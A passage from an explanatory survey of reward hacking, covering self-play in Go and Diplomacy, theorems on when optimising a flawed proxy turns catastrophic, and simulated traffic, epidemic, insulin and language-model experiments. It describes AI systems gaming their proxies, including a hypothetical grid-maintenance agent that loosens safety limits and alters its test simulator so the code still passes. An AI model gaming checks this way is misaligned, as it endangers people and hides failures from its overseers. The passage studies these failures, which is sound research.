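Go has a huge number of possible games, but its rules determine the winner of every finished game. AlphaGo Zero, a program that Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), learned entirely by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had learned partly from human games and had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

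AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and search method, so the match does not isolate the effect of dropping human data. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught program was playing better within a day.

In this setting, a pull towards human play would have held the program back. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that programs trained purely to imitate strong Go players had reached only a middling expert level, and that self-taught programs play in ways people find hard to understand. Strange moves do no harm when the goal is to win, because any move that wins is a good move. When the metric has no error, a larger space of actions only adds ways to succeed.

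### Diplomacy, where the partners matter

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Each unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so a player with ten units has more than 10^14 possible combinations of orders each turn. Players can use their units to support another player's units, and winning almost always requires cooperation. Researchers often study the no-press version, in which players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

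A program called DORA learned this version by self-play, without human data. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant, despite the enormous number of possible turns. But in the seven-player game, a single copy of DORA did no better than average against programs based on human data. When one of those programs played against copies of DORA instead, it lost by a wide margin. DORA had learned conventions that only its own copies followed.

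The scoring rule was exact in both games, so the error came from which players DORA faced. Its proxy reward was its score among copies of itself, while the true reward was its score among people. This difference matters little in a purely competitive two-player game, because an optimal strategy does not lose on average to any opponent. With seven players, how good a move is depends on how the others interpret it.

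Jacob and colleagues addressed this with piKL, a search method with a KL penalty whose reference policy is a network trained to imitate people. The penalty per nat is written λ instead of β. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that network. At λ = 0.001, it beat search without the penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in predicting human moves. The gain in score may be small because the imitation network already partly constrained the unpenalised search, which considered at most 30 moves per player, all drawn from those to which the network gave high probability.

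Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to training in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They tested the resulting program, Diplodocus, against a mixed pool of other programs and in 200 games with 62 human players. Each game with people had one program and six humans, so an equal share of the score was 14.3%.

| Program | Training | Score among programs | Score among people |
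|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Learns the best response to imitated human players | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Self-play that starts from human play, with no pull | 15% | Not tested |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |

The standard errors are about 1 percentage point in games among programs and 3 to 4 in games with people. Diplodocus has a clear advantage over DORA, but Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the human games do not clearly separate it from BRBot or the best human players. DNVI's low score suggests that starting from human play is not enough, since its moves drifted away from human ones during training. DORA's failure was milder than the one with the carbon chains, as it still played about as well as an average participant.

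The pull mainly affected how the program modelled the other players. Diplodocus used λ = 0.0001 when choosing its own moves after the first turn. With λ that small, the penalty for always playing a move that people choose once in 1,000 times is less than a tenth of a percentage point of score. When it predicted the other players, it used values of λ up to 0.1, which kept its predictions much closer to human habits. BRBot had no pull on its own moves, but it trained among human-like partners and did far better with people than DORA. Much of the benefit in Diplomacy therefore came from a more accurate metric, and comparatively little from restraining the program's own moves.

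### Where the extra actions lie

The size of the action space alone predicts little about failure. DORA mastered two-player Diplomacy and AlphaGo Zero mastered Go, although both games have a vast space of actions. The sulphur experiment went wrong with a vocabulary of only 86 symbols, although these combine into a vast number of strings. It helps to check whether the metric is accurate for the actions that a larger space adds.

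In the normal model from the start of the section, there are 1,000 candidates of a familiar kind, for which the proxy works well. The winner has a true value of 2.3 and a score of 4.6. If we add a million unfamiliar candidates that are mostly bad, with an average true value of −5, and the proxy's error for them has a standard deviation of 3, the winner is an unfamiliar candidate with a score of about 10.4 and a true value of about −3.5. If the proxy were as accurate for the new candidates as for the old ones, the highest score among the new ones would be only about 1.9, and the original winner would still be selected. Adding a million familiar candidates instead would raise the winner's true value to 3.4.

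The harm in this example comes from a large region that the designers never used to fit or check the metric, even though the errors within each group are not heavy-tailed. Such regions can appear when a controller gains finer control over its actions, or when a system acts in a world with more possible outcomes than anyone can list.

Testing on ordinary cases does little to reveal either problem. In the glitch example, a designer who checked 500 random candidates would find no glitch about 61% of the time, but a search over 10,000 would almost certainly choose one. A better check is to run the search at increasing strength and have people, or an independent measurement, judge the candidates it chooses.

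## When does the failure become a catastrophe?

The failures described so far did little harm. The carbon chains existed only as text, DORA was an average Diplomacy player, and the cars on the ramp were simulated. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most reward hacking in the literature is just as benign, and that designers can usually change the objective once they notice the problem. Their paper sets out conditions under which reward hacking would be disastrous.

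The argument concerns consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system brought them about. Such an objective lets designers reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Designers could instead score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people, but the system would then be much less likely to find something people don't know how to do.

### Why competence is the danger

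A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and stay on the floor, which is useless but harmless. Marklund and colleagues call the value of this kind of behaviour the contemporary value, V₀. Formally, it is the highest expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designers' goal. It roughly represents the world as it was before anyone deployed the system.

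A superintelligent robot that maximised the scores an untrained network assigns to camera images would rearrange its surroundings to produce the highest-scoring images, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward that an agent can reach by competently maximising a reward unrelated to the designers' goal. In the paper's intended settings, V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V† between the two.

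The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company keeps the value of its present operations. Random edits would also do little damage, because writing a change that the company would accept takes skill. Suppose, however, that the proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent could loosen the limits to reduce shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the code still passes. This would increase both the proxy reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

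Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, later replaced both reference points. They had come to see the lower one as problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually achieve, which is not obvious. The new upper point is the baseline value, V∅, which is the expected value if the designers deploy no agent. The new lower point is the orthogonal value, V⊥. This is the expected value of a course of events that is independent of the designers' preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

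V ≤ η × V⊥ + (1 − η) × V∅.

η is the value the agent has destroyed, as a share of the gap between the two reference points. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny share of the gap.

The paper illustrates the gap with the computer game Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city. The game world has a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. A very short program can fill every cell at random or leave them all empty, and either would destroy the city. A program that short could not describe a city the player wants, or the city the player would most hate, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above the worst possible value. This fits the usual concern that misaligned systems will be indifferent to what people want rather than malicious.

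In a small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of this comes from the good state people have already reached, and 3.7 from the progress they would make from there. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent with an expected return of 3.9, halfway between the two, is 0.5-catastrophic.

Because the definition uses expected values, it can hide rare disasters. An agent that changes nothing 99% of the time and wipes out the whole gap 1% of the time is only 0.01-catastrophic. If it instead doubled the grid world's value in the other 99% of cases, it would not count as catastrophic.

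### How much a safe proxy has to convey

The central theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂. This is the number of bits that the proxy reveals about the true reward. If designers convey their preferences in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least this many bits. For the expected true reward to reach V†, the theorem requires

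I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_att) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The KL term compares two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises an unrelated reward. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that fully understands the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The theorem uses p_att, the attainability of the easiest outcome.

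Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case, to which we add numbers. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a reward of 0, but 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes, just as most random behaviour leaves the robot on the floor. In any environment, only one outcome in 1,000 is attainable. An agent that maximises an unrelated reward in effect picks an attainable outcome at random, so it is safe 1% of the time. The designers want their agent to be safe at least 50% of the time.

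We can divide the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups and let the environment make exactly one group attainable. The designers do not know which group when they write the proxy. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in the attainable group, so for a 50% chance of a safe choice, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in about half of the groups. Rewards are independent, so information about one group does not help predict rewards in the others. In this case, the bound holds with V̄ in place of V̄ + σ̄/2. Raising the chance of a safe choice from 1% to 50% takes an average of at least 2.3 bits per group, or about 2,300 bits in total.

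The KL term therefore reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, and the attainability factor reflects how many alternatives the designers must prepare in case the first ones prove impossible. For the grid agent, an outcome is an entire future of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one such future might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of such futures.

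These figures are illustrations, and the first could be far too high. The bound counts the bits needed to single out a safe outcome, which can be much fewer than the bits needed to describe one fully. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, identifying one takes about 40 bits, however long its full description is. With a 50% threshold and a million alternatives, the simple case then requires about 19 million bits, or 2.4 megabytes. The requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than one in a trillion.

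They may well be that rare. For example, almost every random string as long as a year of grid logs is gibberish. But designers could rule out gibberish with a short instruction. The theorem does not allow for this because it treats the reward of each outcome as unrelated to the rewards of the others.

### Can the agent generalise?

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known clusters. Every outcome in a cluster has the same true reward, and rewards are independent between clusters. The bound has the same form, but p_att is now the probability that the agent can bring about at least one outcome in a given cluster.

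This can greatly change the result. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable in one environment out of 1,000, independently of the others. An agent can reach at least one of them in 63% of environments, so the attainability factor falls from 1,000 to 1.6. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to help this much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case, any environment where one outcome in the cluster is attainable makes all of them attainable, and the factor stays at 1,000.

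Their reply is more convincing for narrow clusters than for broad ones. The broad cluster "the grid runs without damage" includes futures with all kinds of weather and demand, and a capable agent could probably bring about one of them in almost any environment. Designers would need far less information if the agent groups futures as they do. An agent that counted a year of disabled safety limits as "without damage" would have the wrong clusters, and the theorem does not cover how likely that is.

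The theorem also assumes that the set of attainable outcomes reveals nothing about the true reward. This fits poorly with *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, in which the same researchers stress that people have shaped the world to suit themselves. A future that includes a working power grid is attainable partly because people wanted one and built it. An agent could therefore learn something about people's preferences from which futures are attainable.

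The theorem applies to an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for a fixed proxy. Developers often stop training early and deploy a system whose parameters no longer change, and which does not explicitly maximise anything once in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system might still behave as though it did, and call for research on when it is safe. The theorem also does not show how close a system must be to this extreme of capability before it becomes dangerous.

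### How small an error is enough?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) starts from a proxy that is almost entirely correct. In the paper's model, researchers deploy an agent only if its values pass a test of agreement with human values. The agent then optimises the world with ever-increasing power. A proxy is catastrophic if this optimisation always drives human value to its lowest possible level.

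One example is a railway junction where two trains approach and an agent controls two switches. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four outcomes, but a strong optimiser will choose the fourth. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows an error on even one state. With 20 switches there are more than a million configurations, so such a proxy can pass a test that allows an error rate of one in a million.

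The conclusion is less bleak if people consider many states perfect. A fully catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about every perfect state, and usually about one more. If half of all states were perfect, the proxy would have to be wrong about more than half of all states. A proxy with fewer errors could still lead to a bad state if that state tied for the top score.

When states vary continuously, for any test that tolerates errors in a small fraction of cases, there is a catastrophic proxy that passes it. The proof constructs one by adding a narrow spike to the true values at the worst state. The spike can be so thin that sampling almost never finds it, but an optimiser with unlimited power will still find it.

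Cross and colleagues also extend Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes to proxies that include every attribute people care about but may weight them differently. A restaurant agent rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still give up all satisfaction to serve more meals. The possible damage depends on the worst state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If people value that state at η or less, some proxy of this kind will drive the outcome to a value of η or below.

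A proxy can be seriously wrong without leading to the worst such state. Suppose true value is 2a + b, the proxy swaps the weights to give a + 2b, and the squares of a and b can add up to at most 100. Maximising the proxy gives a true value of 17.9 out of a possible 22.4, a loss of 20%. In the worst state, a is zero and the true value is 10, but a proxy would have to give almost all its weight to b to approach it.

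Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown training is likely to produce one, and they describe the proxy with the spike as unnatural. To estimate the likelihood, researchers would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training can produce. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions, so they could assign higher probability to simpler proxies, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the proxies.

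### When is the outcome worse than the starting point?

Optimising a proxy can also leave people worse off without producing the worst possible state. In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth looks for conditions that guarantee this when a proxy omits some of the features that matter. Neth starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on arbitrarily large losses. The theorem's main condition is too weak to guarantee a loss, since the omitted features may be unable to fall far enough. It is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible level, and proxies can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

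Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best attainable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. When it holds, maximising the proxy cannot achieve the best result, because doing so drives every omitted feature to its minimum. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and every attainable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the current state. Under this stronger condition, optimising the proxy to its limit leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

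Suppose that true value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, that neither can be negative, and that limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone. Maximising it gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25, while the best possible total is 6.64. Value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at x = y = 3, but rises slightly from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at x = y = 2. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, but Actual Balance holds only in the first.

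The same agent with the same proxy therefore does harm in one world and a little good in the other. People with more to lose are more likely to end up worse off, which fits Marklund and colleagues' focus on what human activity has already achieved. Actual Balance seems plausible for a working power grid or hospital, where many unmeasured things already go right. But it guarantees only that there will be some loss in the long run, and that loss could be small. Neth points out that the result does not establish how soon the decline begins.

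### Limiting the pressure or changing the objective

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from a uniform random choice among the policies that look best to somebody who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. It then maximises the proxy reward with a KL penalty for moving away from that starting distribution, which is uninformed rather than human-like. The optimisation pressure λ is 1/β, so a larger λ means a weaker penalty. However few bits the designers can convey, some proxy and some λ above zero achieve more than V₀, provided only that the policies in the starting set might differ in true value.

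Suppose there are a million policies that look alike in advance. One is catastrophic, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 2. Another 100,000 are useful, with a true reward of 0.8 and a proxy reward of 1. The rest do nothing, with a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.

| λ | Chance of the catastrophic policy | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.14% | 0.78 |
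| 10 | 18% | 0.66 |
| 20 | 99.98% | 0.00 |

Moderate optimisation pressure mostly selects useful policies because they are so numerous, while strong pressure selects the single policy with the highest proxy score. The best level of pressure depends on how rare the catastrophic policies are and how much the proxy overrates them, which designers usually do not know. The law guarantees that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but gives no method for finding them, and the gain may be very small.

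Limiting the pressure also limits what the system can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent learn human preferences during deployment as well. Designers could correct the agent as they watch it act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or infer what people want from its surroundings. The theorem does not cover an agent that keeps updating its objective, and the researchers leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

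Neth is sceptical of the continual updating that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. Designers would need to measure how much each feature contributes to true value, and if they could, they would hardly need a proxy. A more modest plan is to stop the system whenever true value falls, then try a better proxy. For this to work, people must be able to switch the system off, and to tell that true value is falling and that the system is the cause. The operators of the energy grid might not be able to tell, because they would see fewer outages and no problems in the simulator's output.

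## How badly did simulated traffic, epidemic and insulin controllers fail?

Theorems can show that a loss is possible, but measuring its size requires training a system on a proxy. In a simulator, researchers can write down both the proxy and the true reward, train a policy on the proxy, and score its behaviour with the true reward. Pan and colleagues did this for controllers of increasing capability. Laidlaw and colleagues compared controllers trained with and without regularisation towards a reference policy.

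### Nine flawed proxies

Pan and colleagues used four simulators. The traffic simulator includes the merging ramp described earlier and a bottleneck where a highway narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. The epidemic simulator models COVID-19 in a population like that of Austin, Texas. Each day the controller receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or maintains restrictions on a five-stage scale. The insulin simulator extends a model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. Every five minutes the controller receives a noisy glucose reading and sets a dose. The fourth simulator is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

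| Simulator | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | As above | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | As above | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | As above | Covers speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
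| Epidemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | As above | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Too little weight on movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Low cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. Two of the five count as failures only because of a debatable choice of true reward.

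In the insulin simulator, the proxy is a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood glucose. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits, which might matter to a patient who struggles to pay. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A patient with good insurance might well prefer the more expensive treatment because it lowers the risk.

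In the epidemic simulator, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible signs of illness could provoke unrest, but a government that cared less about this risk would consider it an improvement.

### A sudden change on the ramp

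The merging-traffic controller failed more clearly. It merged normally when it used a small neural network but blocked the ramp when it used a large one. At the network size where the behaviour switched, the proxy reward sharply increased and the true reward sharply decreased. Trends among the smaller networks did not predict this change.

Stopping the ramp car raises the average speed because there are far more cars on the highway than on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges smoothly, all 21 drive at 19 metres per second. If it stops for good, the other 20 can drive at 20 metres per second, and the average is 19.05. If it merges at 10 metres per second and slows the others to 18, the average is only 17.6.

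In this example, partial blocking scores worse than either merging or stopping completely. A controller therefore cannot improve its score by moving gradually from one behaviour to the other, which may be one reason the change is abrupt. Stopping completely raises the proxy, average speed, by only 0.3%, and one car never arrives.

Pan and colleagues also checked three other ways of making a controller more capable, each in a single simulator:

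- **Training time.** In Riverraid, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, both rewards rose at first. With further training the proxy kept rising and the true reward fell.
- **Action resolution.** In the traffic simulator, they rounded each acceleration to a multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.
- **Observation quality.** In the epidemic simulator, they tested more of the population, which gave the controller better information. The proxy reward showed no clear change and the true reward fell slightly.

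The Riverraid result suggests that the count of five failures is too low. The summary of the nine proxies lists underweighted movement in that game as harmless, apparently because the true reward did not fall as networks grew. However, it did fall with longer training.

Enlarging the action space through finer control made the failure worse here, with a proxy that a person might plausibly choose, although extra actions had done no harm with Karwowski and colleagues' random rewards. Finer control also brought almost no gain in proxy reward. The controller settled on a worse way of earning roughly the same score, much like the molecule generator that avoided sulphur by writing long carbon chains.

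### Losses below the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues judge whether training did more harm than good by comparing each trained policy's true reward with that of a reference policy. A fall in true reward as networks grow does not show this. They say a trained policy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the reference policy, provided that the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the reference policy's own behaviour.

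The correlation between proxy and true reward depends on the behaviour used to measure it. Pan and colleagues measured it on controllers early in training and at their highest proxy reward. It was positive for most proxies but negative for average speed on the merging ramp, where Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation under human-like driving.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments. For traffic, the reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving. For the epidemic, it imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used. For insulin, it imitates a conventional dosing algorithm. The true reward in their insulin task is patient health and the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin, which is nearly the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version.

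The fourth environment is a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. Its proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. In the fifth, a language model is trained against a small reward model, and a larger reward model stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true return across five training runs, with traffic and insulin returns in thousands. Higher numbers are better. For regularised policies, it shows the best result among the penalties the researchers tried.

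| Environment | Reference policy | No regularisation | Held close by actions | Held close by occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as by actions | Not trained |

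All five unregularised policies performed worse than their reference policies. For traffic, insulin and the epidemic, training started from the reference policy, so a sensible starting point did not prevent the failure.

The loss varied widely relative to the gain from training on the true reward. It was about 40 times that gain for traffic, 18 times for insulin, 1.8 times for the epidemic and 1.3 times for the tomatoes.

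The failures probably differ in severity because outcomes can get much worse in some environments than in others. A blocked car's commute keeps growing, and a patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. But the epidemic controller can only choose among five levels of restrictions, and the robot can do no worse than leave every tomato dry. This matches the theory of omitted attributes, which says the damage depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall.

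### Small changes in dose, large changes in glucose

The two regularised columns use different penalties. An action-based penalty compares the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy assign to each action in the situations the trained policy encounters. An occupancy-based penalty compares how often the two policies reach each situation, or how often they reach it and take a particular action there.

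For insulin, the best action-based penalty left the policy no better than the reference, while the best occupancy-based penalty achieved 86% of the possible gain. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this with a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference because using insulin lowers the proxy score. Each dose looks ordinary, but the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range.

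A simplified model shows how small differences accumulate. Suppose the effect of each dose on glucose varies randomly around the right amount, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the body corrects 1% of any deviation before the next dose. The trained policy's doses are on average 0.1 units too weak. These shortfalls add up until the body's correction balances them, at a deviation of 10 units. The random variation adds up to a standard deviation of only about 7 units, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

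Each dose has therefore moved by 0.1 standard deviations, but the typical glucose level has moved by 1.4 standard deviations. The KL divergence is 0.005 nats for a dose and about 1 nat for the glucose level, which is about 200 times as large. An action penalty strong enough to prevent this drift would also suppress almost every useful change in dosing.

The two penalties are the same for the language model, because a whole response counts as one action and nothing the model writes changes which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between the penalties to matter more as developers train language models over long conversations and with tools.

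They also prove a guarantee for the occupancy-based penalty. Let each gain be the trained policy's return minus the reference policy's, and let σ be the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy. Then

(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ (proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

Here χ² is another measure of divergence. It is the ratio of the trained policy's occupancy to the reference policy's for each state and action, averaged over the trained policy's behaviour, minus 1. It grows much faster than KL divergence when the trained policy does something the reference policy rarely does.

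Suppose r is 0.8 and the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time in some unusual state. If the trained policy spends 2% of its time there and otherwise behaves like the reference, an improvement is guaranteed once the proxy return rises by 0.36 standard deviations. If it spends half its time there, the proxy return must rise by 9.5 standard deviations. The guarantee doesn't apply to a policy that visits states the reference never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based on actions can give such a guarantee.

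The occupancy-based penalty's advantage over the action-based one was less uniform in practice than the theory suggests. In traffic, the occupancy-based penalty achieved 84% of the possible gain, compared with 73% for the action-based one. In the epidemic simulator, the occupancy-based penalty achieved only 21%, and the action-based one did no better than the reference.

The strength of the penalty mattered as much as its form. With one occupancy-based penalty in the traffic simulator, a strength of 0.00001 gave a median true return of −54, almost as bad as no penalty. At 0.00002 the median was −1.35, but results varied widely between runs. At 0.00004 the policy reliably beat the reference. For insulin, the same type of penalty worked best at 0.01, but at 0.05 the policy scored −113, well below the reference. A very strong penalty should in theory reproduce the reference policy, but a second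 neural network has to estimate the occupancy ratios, and a strong penalty may amplify its errors.

Because small differences accumulate, a bad policy is also hard to detect from its actions. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. On the merging ramp, detectors that averaged the difference over a whole run rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 53% to 55% of the time, while guessing gives 50%. A detector that used the gap between the largest and smallest differences reached 71%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

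### Later experiments in the same simulators

Several groups have since trained controllers in these simulators. Their results support the finding that the proxies fail, but they are not evidence from new domains. They also show that occupancy-based regularisation is less reliable than it appears in the table.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained with the original occupancy-based method still visited some states and actions that the reference policy never did. They traced this to too few updates of the network that estimates the occupancy ratios. More training of that network greatly reduced the time policies spent in those states and actions. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best true return, which designers cannot do when the true reward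 is unknown. The regularised results in the table therefore show what a well-chosen penalty can achieve, and a designer working only from the proxy should expect worse results.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried to correct the proxy instead. Their method collects preferences between runs of the proxy-trained policy and runs of the reference policy, then uses them to learn a correction that mainly lowers the rewards the proxy set too high. The preferences came from a program that knew the true reward, because asking experts would have cost too much. In traffic, epidemic, insulin and tomato tasks, policies trained on the repaired reward beat both the reference policy and policies trained on the original proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties.

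The researchers then trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer. The true return stayed the same or improved in the traffic and epidemic simulators, but eventually fell in the insulin simulator. The repaired insulin reward was still a proxy, and its remaining errors appeared only when policies were optimised more than they had been during the repair.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a more basic limit of penalties in small grid worlds. A penalty can produce a better policy only if some strength λ ranks that policy above both the reference and the policy that games the proxy. Suppose the reference has a proxy return of 5, a truly better policy has 8 at a distance of 2 from the reference, and a gaming policy has 12 at a distance of 3. If the penalty is λ times the distance, the better policy beats the reference only when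 λ is below 1.5 and beats the gaming policy only when λ is above 4, so no penalty strength works.

If the gaming policy were at a distance of 6, any λ between 1 and 1.5 would work. The method therefore works only if gaming is much further from ordinary behaviour than real improvement is. In many of the grid-world tests, no suitable λ existed.

### What the simulators leave out

Neither set of experiments measures how often ordinary proxies fail. Pan and colleagues designed all nine of their proxies to be flawed. Laidlaw and colleagues took three of their environments from that work, which had used them as examples of reward hacking. They also adjusted the training settings so that policies would optimise the proxy properly and reward hacking would occur without regularisation. This is a reasonable way to compare remedies, but it makes five failures out of five weak evidence about the chance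 of failure elsewhere.

The omissions can also be large. In the version of the epidemic task that Liu and colleagues describe, the true reward weights infections at 10, political cost at 10 and the level of restrictions at 0.1. The proxy leaves out political cost. The quantities have different scales, so the weights do not show exactly how much each one matters, but few governments would ignore public opinion entirely.

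Whether a controller passes or fails can also depend on which true reward is chosen, as the two opposite versions of the insulin task show. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) defines two true rewards for each of the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators. One of the insulin rewards treats the patient's death as a separate case.

The simulated losses can overstate the harm because nobody in the simulation intervenes. On a real ramp, a driver stuck behind a stationary car would call the police or take over the controls. In the simulator, the cars wait until the run ends, so the traffic loss depends partly on how long the run lasts. With a real insulin pump, a patient or doctor could also notice abnormal readings.

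But simulators can also understate the harm, because a controller can only exploit what the programmers included. For example, the epidemic controller cannot make its figures look better by discouraging people from getting tested. When a simulator allows something unexpected, it is usually by accident. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, and some controllers found a bug that held it still at the start of the level while the game continued.

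## What happens to language and image models trained against a learned reward?

No formula measures how good a summary or a picture is, so developers usually train on the score of a reward model. The reward model learns people's preferences from a narrow sample of outputs. The policy can produce almost any text, so it can easily reach outputs on which the score is a poor measure of what people prefer.

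### Gibberish with a near-perfect score

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. In one experiment, the reward came from a classifier that judged whether Amazon product reviews were positive.

Without a KL penalty, the model continued every passage printed in the paper with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave such text an average score equivalent to a 99.97% probability of being positive. With an entropy bonus, the text was more varied but still made no sense, and the average score was about the same. This supports the earlier point that making a policy more random does not keep it close to sensible behaviour.

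The paper reports human ratings for models trained with a KL penalty, but not for the gibberish. One of these models was trained against a reward model learned from 5,000 human comparisons, with the penalty adjusted to keep the policy about 10 nats from the original model. People preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. They preferred them to those of a model trained against the review classifier 77% of the time, so the choice of proxy still mattered.

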